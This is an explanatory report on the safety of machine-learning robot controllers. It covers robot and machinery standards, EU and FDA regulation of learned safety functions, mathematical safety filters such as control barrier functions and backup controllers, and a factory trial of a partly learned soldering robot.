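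A vision model that misses crouching workers has this kind of fault. Given the same image, a frozen network normally makes the same mistake every time, and so does every copy of it. Adding a second camera with the same network therefore gives much less protection than adding a second contactor. If the two cameras have similar views, both will probably miss the same worker.

The error rate depends on what happens in front of the camera as well as on how long the camera has been running. Suppose a worker comes within reach of the packing arm 20 times an hour, and the vision model misses one approach in 10,000. On average, it would miss someone once every 500 hours, or 2 × 10⁻³ times per hour. That is 20,000 times the limit for level e, which this arm needs at full speed. To stay within the limit, the model could miss no more than one approach in 200 million.

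Testing alone would be an impractical way to show such a low miss rate. To be 95% confident of it, engineers would need about 600 million independent approaches without a miss. The approaches would also have to be typical of the workplace, and engineers would have to repeat the test after retraining the model. Many misses would not injure anyone, and another sensor might catch some of them. But a performance level describes how reliable the safety function is, so a miss counts against the vision model even if the worker happens to escape injury.

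Ordinary safety software can have systematic faults too, and the Siemens figures do not include programming mistakes. Engineers look for such mistakes by checking the program against its specification, but a learned model often has no specification. TR 5469 adds that engineers may be unable to isolate one behaviour of the network to check it, and that tests cover only a small share of the possible inputs.

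An ISO/IEC report treats neural networks differently from other components. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

### What changed in the 2025 robot standard

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2025 edition took nearly eight years to write and replaced the 2011 edition. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. The Robot Report says the main change is that the new edition explicitly states requirements for safety functions that the old one only implied.

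The American National Standards Institute's overview, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, lists other changes to Part 1. The standard now sorts robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions, and includes a test for the maximum force of Class I robots. It also has cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. Neither account lists machine learning among the main changes. The rules for stops, speeds and forces are helpful because they apply whether a person or a trained network chose the movement, but engineers cannot use them to judge whether the network chooses well.

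The new edition also incorporated ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Two of its methods are especially important for robots without fences. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people, but not hard enough to hurt them. Speed and separation monitoring requires it to slow down or stop before contact.

The force limits depend on the part of the body. For steady force, as when an arm traps someone against a table, ISO/TS 15066 allowed 140 newtons on the hand or chest and 65 on the face. A brief impact on the hand could be twice as strong. It also limited pressure, because a narrow edge hurts more than a flat surface at the same force. These pressure limits came from a study of when 100 adult volunteers began to feel pain.

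Pain usually begins well before injury, so the limits are cautious for a blunt robot touching a healthy adult, but they are little use if the gripper holds a knife. Engineers therefore measure contact with the actual tool and workpiece, at the places where the robot could hit or trap someone. They can also use a separate safety controller to stop a learned controller from exceeding the force limit.

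The standard does not cover surgery or healthcare. It can cover the arms of an industrial humanoid, but no dedicated standard yet covers how a balancing humanoid should stop.

### How much distance a robot needs

For a light curtain, engineers calculate the minimum distance from the danger with a formula from ISO 13855:

S = K × T + C

The curtain must be at least K × T + C from the machine, where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total time needed to stop the machine, and C allows for how far a hand can get through the curtain before it is detected. Ding and colleagues give K as 1.6 metres a second for walking and 2 for reaching with a hand or arm. C, in millimetres, is 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If the machine takes half a second to stop and d is 30 millimetres, the distance for a walking person is 0.8 metres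 plus about 0.13 metres for C, or about 0.93 metres.

Speed and separation monitoring is more complicated because the robot may be moving towards the person. Engineers need to add up four distances:

S = vₚ × (Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣ × Tᵣ + B + M

Here vₚ and vᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot. Tᵣ is the reaction time, from when the person comes too close until the robot starts to brake, and Tₛ is the time it takes to brake. B is how far the robot moves while braking. M is a margin for reaching and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

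Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre a second. The robot needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to brake, and the margins add up to 0.3 metres. The table compares two reaction times.

| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot stops | 0.64 m | 1.28 m |
| Robot moves before braking | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
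| Robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margins | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.19 m | 2.23 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the distance needed. With the longer reaction time, the two-metre boundary at the packing bench would be too close for an arm moving at 1 metre a second to stop before contact.

Learned vision can easily add that much delay. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and, to avoid stopping for shadows, the software waits until five in a row show a person. This wait can take half a second, not counting computing time. Engineers can reduce the delay by having the robot react to a single picture, but then it may stop so often that somebody is tempted to switch the protection off.

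Engineers can account for slow detection and inaccurate positions in the formula by increasing the reaction time or the margins. They cannot account for a person whom the model never detects, because no distance is long enough if the robot does not start to brake. The calculation is therefore valid only if engineers have separate evidence that detection works.

### Three uses of AI around safety functions

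ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes three cases, all of which could occur at the packing bench. In the first, AI is part of the safety function, like the vision model that decides when the arm has to slow down. In the second, an ordinary safety function guards a machine controlled by AI. For example, a laser scanner may slow the arm whatever its learned controller commands. In the third, engineers use AI to design a safety function, for instance by asking a language model to suggest dangerous scenarios or write part of the safety program.

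An ordinary guard around an AI-controlled machine is the easiest of these to justify. Engineers can calculate a performance level for the guard's scanner and its connection to the brakes, but they also have to show that the guard covers all the serious hazards. A scanner that detects people will not detect that the arm is about to drop a heavy part. A safety filter is a more elaborate guard, a program that blocks a learned controller's unsafe commands.

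TR 5469 suggests measures for AI inside the safety function, including checks on the training data, tests of the whole system, different models working side by side, and monitoring after release. When AI helps design the function, people can check the result before anyone relies on it, and the finished function may contain no AI. The danger is that reviewers overlook a mistake that looks plausible.

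A technical report provides information, and manufacturers cannot certify a product against it. ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow it. They list Part 3, which contains examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on April 11, 2026. The draft can still change substantially.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, and replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but for six categories they must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), four of the six are mechanical products, such as vehicle lifts, and the other two concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using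 machine learning approaches".

One of these two categories covers safety components sold separately, which can consist entirely of software under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The other covers safety systems built into a machine, and the notified body assesses only those systems, not the whole machine. The law thus separates the safety function from everything else, as engineers traditionally do. If a robot has a learned movement controller and an ordinary light curtain, the learned controller does not make this assessment necessary.

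The EU singled out machine learning out of concern that manufacturers might not be able to fully assess its risks before selling a product, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021). The Regulation allows the Commission to add a category with a serious potential risk to the compulsory list if suitable standards are missing or the methods of risk assessment are uncertain. This is a reasonable basis for caution, but the EU was not responding to a record of accidents, so the listing is not evidence that AI safety functions have hurt people.

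Mahler (2024) explains in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not go beyond the task and movement space that its designers defined. People must also be able to correct it. The limits on task and movement are hard to apply because the user often decides what a robot does and where, and may later give it a new arm or new software.

The Regulation also requires such machines to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. Accident investigators have lacked this kind of record. According to Mahler, however, the data are meant only for showing an authority that the machine complies, and investigators or injured workers may need other laws to get the data.

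An autonomous mobile machine must either stay in a defined area or be able to detect obstacles and people. Mahler applies this requirement to hospitals, where a transport robot might stay in the pharmacy or laboratory wing, but one that uses public corridors would have to detect patients and visitors.

Certificates that notified bodies issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire. If the new AI requirements apply to a product with one of these certificates, the manufacturer can get a supplementary certificate for the AI part alone, according to the European Commission.

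### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term clearly covers a safety function that keeps learning while in use. But most of today's trained models stop learning before they are installed, so the law's practical effect depends largely on whether the term covers them too.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the stricter rules cover frozen models, whose parameters no longer change, because their behaviour still came from learning and can be opaque and unpredictable. This fits lawmakers' reasons for the rules, which according to Mahler include dependence on data and opacity, since a frozen vision model has both properties.

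The Regulation's wording suggests that a frozen network is not "self-evolving", contrary to Intertek's reading. Such a network does not evolve by itself, and if every trained network qualified, "self-evolving" would add almost nothing to the phrase "using machine learning". The Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider how a machine is intended to evolve over its lifetime, which makes most sense for behaviour that changes after sale. Intertek cites no court decision or official ruling to support its reading. It also sells assessments, so it would benefit if more products needed them.

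The narrower reading is probably closer to the text, although the broader one better serves its purpose. From an engineering point of view, a frozen model deserves independent scrutiny because its errors are systematic and hard to find. Continued learning also makes test results go out of date. A law could require an assessment in both cases and set stricter rules for models that continue to learn.

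The dispute matters less for person detectors sold separately. These devices are on a second list in the Regulation, and companies that sell them this way can do their own assessment only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission confirms that they otherwise need a notified body. Without suitable standards for AI, a company selling a frozen detector would probably need a notified body whichever reading is right. The classification matters more for a robot manufacturer that builds the same detector into its own machine.

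Official guidance on AI safety functions is not settled. In April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) described a "wide variety of positions" on the subject, so the subgroup's leader wrote a basic proposal for the other experts to discuss. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the draft guide still lacked full approval in October. The Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters on November 5, but none of them covers AI safety functions. The guide will not be binding, and courts will follow the Regulation's text.

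It is also unclear when retraining a model counts as a "substantial modification". A change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for new protective measures. A manufacturer that announces regular updates from the start could argue that they do not count, even if each update changes the model's behaviour. The group writing the guide reported slow progress on this term as well.

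Four European manufacturers' associations have asked the EU to postpone the two machine-learning categories, according to IBF Solutions. The EU amended the Regulation in July 2026 without postponing them.

### How machinery left the main part of the AI Act

The July amendment changed how the Machinery Regulation relates to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Under the original plan, an AI safety component that needed assessment by a notified body under the machinery rules would also have been "high-risk" under the AI Act, and its manufacturer would have had to follow both laws.

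The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act, so most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which have to apply by August 2, 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety rules in Europe, notes that manufacturers should no longer need two separate assessments. Until there are AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act.

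Trade unions object that this leaves a gap. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system does not recognise a person and leaves no record of why. The confederation argues that machinery will have no equivalent rules on matters such as training data until the Commission acts, and that standards cannot replace legal obligations.

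Most of the gap in AI requirements for machinery comes from a delay that covers all regulated products, not from moving machinery to another list. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for these products to August 2, 2028, so they would not have applied to forklifts before then even without the move. The machinery rules on independent assessment and data recording still start in January 2027. The unions have a stronger argument about the content of the future requirements, because nobody has seen them. The Commission has to ensure protection consistent with the AI Act, but it could still leave out or weaken details when it transfers the requirements.

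The dispute about frozen networks could also affect these future rules. The AI Act generally treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment. If a frozen model built into a robot does not count as "self-evolving", and the machine needs no such assessment for another reason, the model may be subject to neither assessment by a notified body in 2027 nor the additional AI requirements in 2028.

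### Medical robots

Medical device manufacturers follow different standards. The most general is ISO 14971, which covers risk management for all medical devices. Manufacturers identify hazards, estimate the risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the device's benefits. They must also keep collecting information after the device goes on sale and revise their assessment when necessary. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk, so manufacturers must define and justify their own criteria.

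Engineers can estimate the probability of harm in two steps. Suppose a surgical navigation system shows an instrument in the wrong place in one operation in 1,000, and one in 50 of these errors leads to an injury. The probability of injury is then 1/1,000 × 1/50, or one in 50,000 operations. The error rate is often unknown for new software, and the chance that an error leads to injury depends on the surgeon and the anatomy.

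Under ISO 14971, manufacturers who cannot estimate the probability of harm must consider the possible consequences without that estimate. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, is stricter in one respect. When manufacturers decide how rigorously to develop a piece of software, they must assume that it will fail. They can then take account of protection outside the software. This assumption spares them from inventing a failure rate for a neural network, but it does not help them improve the network.

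IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019, covers robotically assisted surgical equipment, including robots that have no autonomy and are controlled directly by a surgeon. Besides basic protection against electric shock and mechanical injury, it covers "essential performance", meaning clinical functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. For a robot holding an instrument inside a patient, keeping the instrument steady might be such a function. Cutting the power, the usual response to a hazard in a factory, could then injure the patient.

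Surgical robots remain more directly subject to the AI Act than factory robots. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the European Parliament wanted to remove medical devices and several other regulated products, along with machinery, from the Act's direct requirements. The final law removed only machinery. High-risk AI in medical devices will therefore have to meet the Act's requirements from August 2028, although the Commission can limit those that duplicate medical device rules.

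The United States has gone further in regulating how learned software may change. Normally, a manufacturer needs new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In guidance for AI devices finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

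A company might plan to retrain a model that outlines arteries in scans so that it also works with a new type of scanner. The plan would specify which scans the company may use for training, which separate scans it must use for testing, and how accurate the new version must be. The company could release the new version without another application only if it passed the tests. A change outside the plan, such as using the model to guide a cutting tool, would need a new review.

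This approach doesn't depend on what "self-evolving" means, because the FDA's guidance covers both automatic updates and those that engineers make. Each version has to pass tests that the regulator has seen in advance, but those tests were designed before anyone knew what the new version would get wrong. If all the test scans come from patients with ordinary anatomy, a model can pass the tests at every update and still get the artery's location wrong in a patient with unusual anatomy.

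## Mathematical safety guarantees for learned controllers

Control theorists can sometimes prove a claim that covers every case, while tests cover only the cases that engineers think of and have time to run. The claim is usually that a robot that starts in a safe state will always stay in a safe state, provided that the mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings is correct. The learned controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof is about the safety filter that checks its commands.

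### Control-invariant sets

A rule such as "stay at least 0.5 metres from people" is not enough to prove that a robot is safe, because the robot can obey it now and be unable to obey it a moment later. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Suppose a mobile robot that can brake at 2 metres per second squared is 0.6 metres from a stationary person and moving towards them at 1.5 metres per second. It is still obeying the rule, but it needs 0.56 metres to stop, so it would end up about 4 centimetres from the person.

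Engineers therefore remove such states from the safe set until what remains is control-invariant. This means that from every state in the set, at least one available command keeps the robot in the set. In symbols, a set S is control-invariant if

for every x ∈ S there is a u ∈ U(x) such that f(x, u) ∈ S

Here x is the state, such as the robot's position and speed, and U(x) contains the commands available in that state. The model f gives the next state. For the mobile robot, with distance d and speed v, one such set contains every state where d − v²/4 is at least 0.5. The term v²/4 is the braking distance, and full braking always keeps the robot in the set.

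If the robot is in S now and the filter allows only commands that keep it there, the robot will be in S at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step.

Finding a large control-invariant set is much harder. A six-joint arm has 12 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. If engineers divided each variable into 100 values, they would have 10²⁴ combinations to check. In practice, they accept a smaller control-invariant set or check only the states the robot is about to enter.

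### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h(x), measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast the margin can shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The margin can therefore shrink quickly when the robot is far from the edge, but not at all at the edge. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. The theorem states that a system stays in a set exactly when it never moves outward at the boundary.

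At each step, the filter minimises ½‖u − k(x)‖² to find the command u that satisfies this condition and is closest to k(x), the learned controller's command. If k(x) already satisfies the condition, it passes unchanged. For most robot models, a computer can solve this optimisation problem in less than a millisecond.

Consider a robot that must stay 0.5 metres from a stationary person. Let h = d − 0.5 and α(h) = 2h, and assume that the robot can change speed instantly. The distance shrinks at the approach speed v, so the condition becomes

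v ≤ 2 × (d − 0.5)

The speed limit at 1.0 metre is 1.0 metre a second, so the filter cuts a request for 1.5 metres a second to 1.0. The limit at 0.6 metres is 0.2 metres a second. The robot keeps approaching the 0.5-metre boundary but never crosses it. Safety standards set a separation distance for a given speed, whereas this filter adjusts the speed continuously as the distance changes.

To build such a filter, engineers need the robot's equations of motion, an accurate measurement of its state, and a function h for which a suitable command always exists. Engineers can easily get h wrong. In the example, if the robot is moving at 1.5 metres a second, the filter first intervenes 1.25 metres from the person, and the robot would then have to brake at 3 metres per second squared. If it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 1.125 metres to stop and ends up about 13 centimetres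 from the person. To prevent this, engineers would have to include the braking distance in h.

A filter that keeps everyone safe can also stop the robot from doing its job. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) concerns unwanted resting points where a robot can get stuck.

### When the sensor is wrong

Now suppose that the distance sensor reads 0.3 metres too far. The filter uses the reading, so it applies the wrong speed limit.

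| True distance | Sensor reading | Correct speed limit | Limit the filter applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.3 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.8 m | 0 | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.6 m | Must back away | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0.5 m | Must back away | 0 |

At 1.0 metre, the filter now passes the request for 1.5 metres a second unchanged. The robot crosses the true boundary at 0.6 metres a second and settles 0.2 metres from the person, where the sensor reads 0.5. The filter has applied its rule correctly at every step and the theorem still holds, but it now guarantees only that the sensor reading does not fall below 0.5 metres.

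Ames and colleagues point out that a barrier filter brings a robot back if noise or modelling errors push it out of the safe set. With an accurate sensor, a robot 0.3 metres from the person would have to back away at 0.4 metres a second. This correction fails when the sensor is wrong, because its readings do not show that the robot has left the safe set.

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the same failure on a Segway that had to stop before a line 2 metres away. In simulation, the researchers made the measured position lag 0.4 metres behind the true one. The Segway crossed the line after three seconds, while its estimated position stayed on the safe side. A real Segway that estimated its position with a camera also crossed the line. When the researchers changed the filter to allow for errors of up to 0.4 metres, both the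 simulated and the real Segway stayed safe.

In the worked example, the equivalent is to stop the robot when the sensor reads 0.8 metres. If the sensor is accurate, the robot stops 0.8 metres away, which may be too far to hand anything over. Engineers also need to know how large the error can get. Cosner and colleagues measured their error limit with a motion-capture system, which most factories don't have. According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), one common type of robust filter protects the original safe set only if the errors are small. With larger errors, the guarantee covers an enlarged set that includes states engineers wanted to avoid.

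*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared several filters on a simulated drone, with 1,000 flights for each filter and error level. With small errors in the drone's estimate of its own state, a standard barrier filter allowed a collision in 0.1% of flights. When the errors were three times as large, the rate rose to 17.7%. Three filters from earlier work that were meant to tolerate such errors still had collisions in 4% to 16% of flights. Another prevented all collisions by choosing only commands that were safe for every position the drone might be in, but each calculation took about 45 milliseconds, nearly 100 times as long as the standard filter's.

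The two filters that Rober and colleagues designed allowed no collisions. One uses a small neural network to choose the extra margin, and the researchers also tested it on a four-legged robot walking between two obstacles. The robot underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers deliberately added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The standard filter allowed collisions in three of ten trials, and the learned filter in none.

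Even after ten trials without a collision, the true collision rate could be about one in four. The researchers had also set the learned filter's error limits to cover both the drift and the sideways error, but a factory engineer may not know how wrong the robot's position estimate is. They acknowledge that the learned margin has no formal guarantee.

No extra margin helps if the vision model misses a person entirely, as with the crouching worker at the packing bench.

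### Predictive control with a safe terminal set

A barrier filter uses only how fast the margin is shrinking now, while a predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a predictive filter for which engineers must supply a model of the robot, the limits on its states and commands, and a terminal set of states in which they already know how to keep the robot safe indefinitely. For an arm with good brakes, the terminal set could be standstill away from any obstacle.

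At each step, the filter looks for a sequence of N commands that keeps every predicted state within the limits and ends in the terminal set. From all such sequences, it picks the one whose first command is closest to the learned controller's request:

minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖, subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), xᵢ ∈ X, uᵢ ∈ U and x_N ∈ S_T

Here u_L is the requested command, u₀ is the first command in the plan, X and U are the sets of permitted states and commands, and S_T is the terminal set. For example, if a learned controller requests a fast reach towards a tray, the filter allows it if some plan starts with that movement and still stops the arm before it reaches the fence. Otherwise, the filter slows the arm down.

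The robot carries out only the first command, and then the filter makes a new plan. If the filter cannot find one, the robot continues with the old plan, which still leads to the terminal set. The proof relies on this old plan, so it fails if the robot does not move as predicted. An arm carrying a heavier part than the model assumes may brake too slowly and hit the fence.

Wabersich and Zeilinger account for uncertainty by tightening the limits to leave a margin for the robot to drift from its predicted path. This margin has to grow with each step because the errors accumulate. Safety then holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99%, and the accuracy of that figure depends on how well the engineers have estimated the model's possible error. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they later warned that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail.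 They proposed a second optimisation problem that always has a solution, which steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

According to *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023), predictive filters typically have larger safe sets than barrier filters, so they can leave the learned controller more freedom. But their optimisation can take too long for a fast robot.

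### Backup controllers

Engineers can avoid the optimisation if they already have a reliable way to stop the robot. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) combines a learned controller with a backup controller that brings the robot to a safe resting state and keeps it there. For a running robot, the backup would slow it down and then keep it balanced on its feet.

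Before each step, a program simulates the learned controller's next command, followed by up to N steps of the backup controller. If the simulated robot comes to rest without entering an unsafe state, the real robot carries out the command. If not, the backup takes over. It can still stop the robot safely, because the program confirmed this before allowing the previous command. The learned controller regains control as soon as its commands pass the check again.

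Bastani's proof assumes nothing about how the learned controller works. Even the part of the backup that slows the robot can be a trained neural network, because the program checks in simulation that the network will succeed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) covers the case where the model of the robot's movement is itself learned and uncertain. Its proof also assumes nothing about the learned controller and depends only on the backup controller and the analysis of the uncertainty.

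The method needs an accurate model, accurate perception of obstacles, and a safe resting state. Most industrial arms have such a state, but a surgical instrument holding a blood vessel closed may not. If people are moving nearby, the simulation also has to predict where they will go. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) relaxes one of these requirements by proving that a filter can keep the true state safe using only an estimate of it, if engineers know how large the error can be.

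The backup also has to take over in time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of robots that use learned predictions of their actions' effects, recommends reporting the maximum delay and the sensors the protection depends on. If the filter uses the same faulty prediction as the learned controller, it may let through a dangerous command because of the same error that led the controller to issue it.

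A backup can also take over too often. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket where it could hide. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at 3 metres a second, twice the robot's top speed. With Bastani's method, the ordinary controller was in charge 55% of the time, and the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. With a barrier filter built around the same backup, the ordinary controller was in charge only 29% of the time.

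A method called gatekeeper left the ordinary controller in charge 88% of the time, and the robot reached its goal. Bastani's method checks only whether the robot could switch to the backup after one more step, while gatekeeper also checks whether it could switch later. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the ordinary controller's command in every state where Bastani's method would, and sometimes in others. The percentages are averages from only five simulated runs, and a person in a real hallway would be harder to predict than the obstacle.

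### When the safe set is learned

Exact control-invariant sets are hard to calculate, so some researchers train neural networks to approximate them. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, did this for a robot arm and measured how far the result was from a true control-invariant set. Given the arm's posture and direction of movement, their network estimates the highest speed from which the arm can still stop without hitting an obstacle or exceeding its limits. They trained the first version on 600,000 calculated examples, which took about ten hours to generate.

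The network can overestimate the safe speed, so the researchers subtracted a margin. With a 30% margin, for example, an estimate of 2 radians a second becomes a limit of 1.4.

They then sampled 100,000 states near the edge of each learned set and searched for a way to keep the arm inside. The search failed for 0.91% of the states with four moving joints and 0.72% with five. A failed search does not prove that no solution exists, so the true shares may be lower. But a guarantee requires the share to be zero across all states, including unsampled ones. Lunardi and colleagues write that all guarantees are lost if the set is not exactly control-invariant.

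They therefore looked for conditions that are easier to meet. Their controllers allow the arm to leave the set as long as it can return within a limited number of steps. The least strict condition failed for 0.02% of the sampled states when the arm had four joints and 0.071% when it had five. The researchers proved that their controllers would keep the arm safe if the set met the appropriate condition everywhere, but they could not show that it does.

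They also added a safe abort. If the controller cannot find a new plan, the arm follows its last good plan to a state in the learned set and then brakes to a stop. The set no longer has to be control-invariant, but the arm must be able to stop from every state in it, and the computer must calculate the braking movement in time. In simulation, it did so within 5 milliseconds in 99.76% of cases.

The researchers tested each controller in 400 simulations where the arm had to reach a target close to a ball and the ground. A simple controller without a terminal condition failed almost 70% of the time when it planned 15 steps ahead. The best controller with a learned safe set failed less than 2% of the time when it planned 45 steps ahead with a margin above 30%.

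A third controller used the traditional condition that every plan must end at standstill, and it never failed. However, its score for reaching the target quickly and smoothly was more than 30% worse than the best possible, compared with about 18% worse for the learned-set controllers with large margins. In these tests, the traditional condition was safer, and the main benefit of the learned set was better performance.

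The results also depended on the model. The learned-set controllers failed more often as the researchers made larger random changes to the arm's simulated masses and other inertial properties, but they still did better than the simple controller.

In a test, a real six-joint arm followed a box in a person's hand without hitting an obstacle or exceeding a limit. This is weaker evidence than it appears. Because of friction in the joints, the researchers had the controller calculate each step from its own previous prediction instead of from measurements of the arm, so they did not test whether it could respond when the arm strayed from the plan. The 15-centimetre gap between the arm and the box was part of the target position, not a safety limit. The modelled obstacles were the ground and a fixed frame. The researchers have not yet combined the method with a learned controller, but they list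 this as future work.

The strength of a safety guarantee depends on what the learned part does. In Bastani's method, a trained network can propose how to stop, but a separate program checks the proposal against a trusted model. A bad proposal causes an unnecessary stop, but the proof still holds. In Lunardi and colleagues' method, the network decides which states count as safe, so the proof holds only if the network is right everywhere, and the evidence for that comes from tests. The same is true of the network that chooses the margin in Rober and colleagues' filter.

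Researchers can sometimes prove properties of a network directly. But according to Lunardi and colleagues, one common approach gives very conservative limits, and the running time of another grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

The researchers deliberately sampled states near the edge, where violations are most likely, so the 0.91% is not an accident rate. A robot that rarely goes there would commit far fewer violations. But a learned controller rewarded for speed may spend much of its time near the edge, because the fastest permitted movements are there.

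### Harms that depend on meaning

All these methods require engineers to express safety as conditions on quantities they can measure or estimate, such as distance ≥ 0.5 metres or force ≤ 140 newtons. A hospital robot could meet every physical condition, moving slowly, gripping a syringe gently and keeping a safe distance, and still hand a nurse the wrong drug. The right syringe and the wrong one may have the same shape and weight, and no function of the robot's position and speed can distinguish them.

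*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives two other examples: a humanoid robot puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table, and an autonomous surgical robot removes a healthy organ. The first is easier to prevent because engineers can set a limit on the table's angle once they have thought of the danger, although they will never think of every such danger in a home. In the second, a filter can keep the instrument inside a chosen region, but someone or something still has to choose that region, and if the choice is wrong, the filter will keep the instrument where it does harm.

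Success at even an ordinary task can be hard to define in physical terms. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot can complete all the movements of washing a cup without getting it clean, so engineers need a separate, observable test of cleanliness.

*Human-AI Safety* proposes extending safety filters to harms of this kind. In one of its examples, an AI system is about to give a user advice that could lead them to put an unsuitable bowl in a microwave, and the filter changes the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The filter would have to predict how the user will interpret the advice and recognise the result as dangerous. It would probably need a learned model for both, and engineers would again have to test whether that model is right.

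Engineers can sometimes replace a question of meaning with a simple check. A hospital could keep the robot's gripper closed until the barcode on the syringe matches the patient's prescription. A program can enforce that rule exactly, and engineers can prove that the gripper never opens without a match. The proof would not cover a mislabeled syringe or a wrong prescription.

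## Trials of learned and humanoid robots

A mathematical proof about a safety filter depends on assumptions about the sensors, the motors and the people nearby. A trial tests them together, so it can reveal a fault that nobody included in the model. But published trials of learned robots are mostly short, and they usually measure how often the robot finished its task rather than how often it put someone in danger.

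### A soldering station without a fence

Neuromeka, a South Korean robot manufacturer, tested a partly learned system in its own motor factory. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a station where two robot arms insert three cables into each motor's circuit board and solder them. The cables bend, the motors arrive in random positions, and each hole is at most 0.6 millimetres wider than the cable tip. A robot that repeats a stored path cannot handle this much variation, so workers had done the job by hand.

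The engineers used learned control only where the robot had to adapt. A conventional program sets the order of the steps, and the arms follow stored paths for the predictable movements. Trained networks control how the robot grips the motor, inserts the cable and brings in the soldering iron. Each needed less than 20 minutes of recorded data. The insertion network also estimates the probability that the cable is fully inserted, and the program moves on when that estimate passes 95%.

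The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, not counting three stoppages for a jammed solder feeder and missing cables. It took 159 seconds per motor when nobody was in its way, compared with 141 for an experienced worker. Of its 324 insertion-and-soldering operations, 322 succeeded, or 99.4%. This is a rate per cable, although the paper also calls it a product-level pass rate. Both failures involved the black cable. Each motor has only one, so two motors needed repair and 98.1% were right the first time.

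In both failures, the cable tip caught on the edge of the hole, and the robot kept pushing until the cable bent and suddenly snapped in. The cable and gripper vibrated, and for a moment the cable was fully inserted. The network detected this, the program ended the insertion, and the cable then settled partly out of the hole. The software that shut down the Mars Polar Lander's engines too early had also acted on a momentary signal. Neuromeka's engineers have since changed the program to end the insertion only after the network has detected success continuously for half a second.

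A badly seated cable took about 47 seconds to repair. The same mistake would be much more serious in the part of the system that protects people, if wrongly detecting just once that nobody was there could restart the arms.

That protection also relied on a neural network. A laser sensor scanned the area, and the network estimated ten times a second which parts of it contained something other than the robot. The arms slowed to 70% of normal speed when something came near the table, and stopped when it entered the work area. They resumed automatically once it had gone, as the driverless forklift in Washington State did before it killed a worker.

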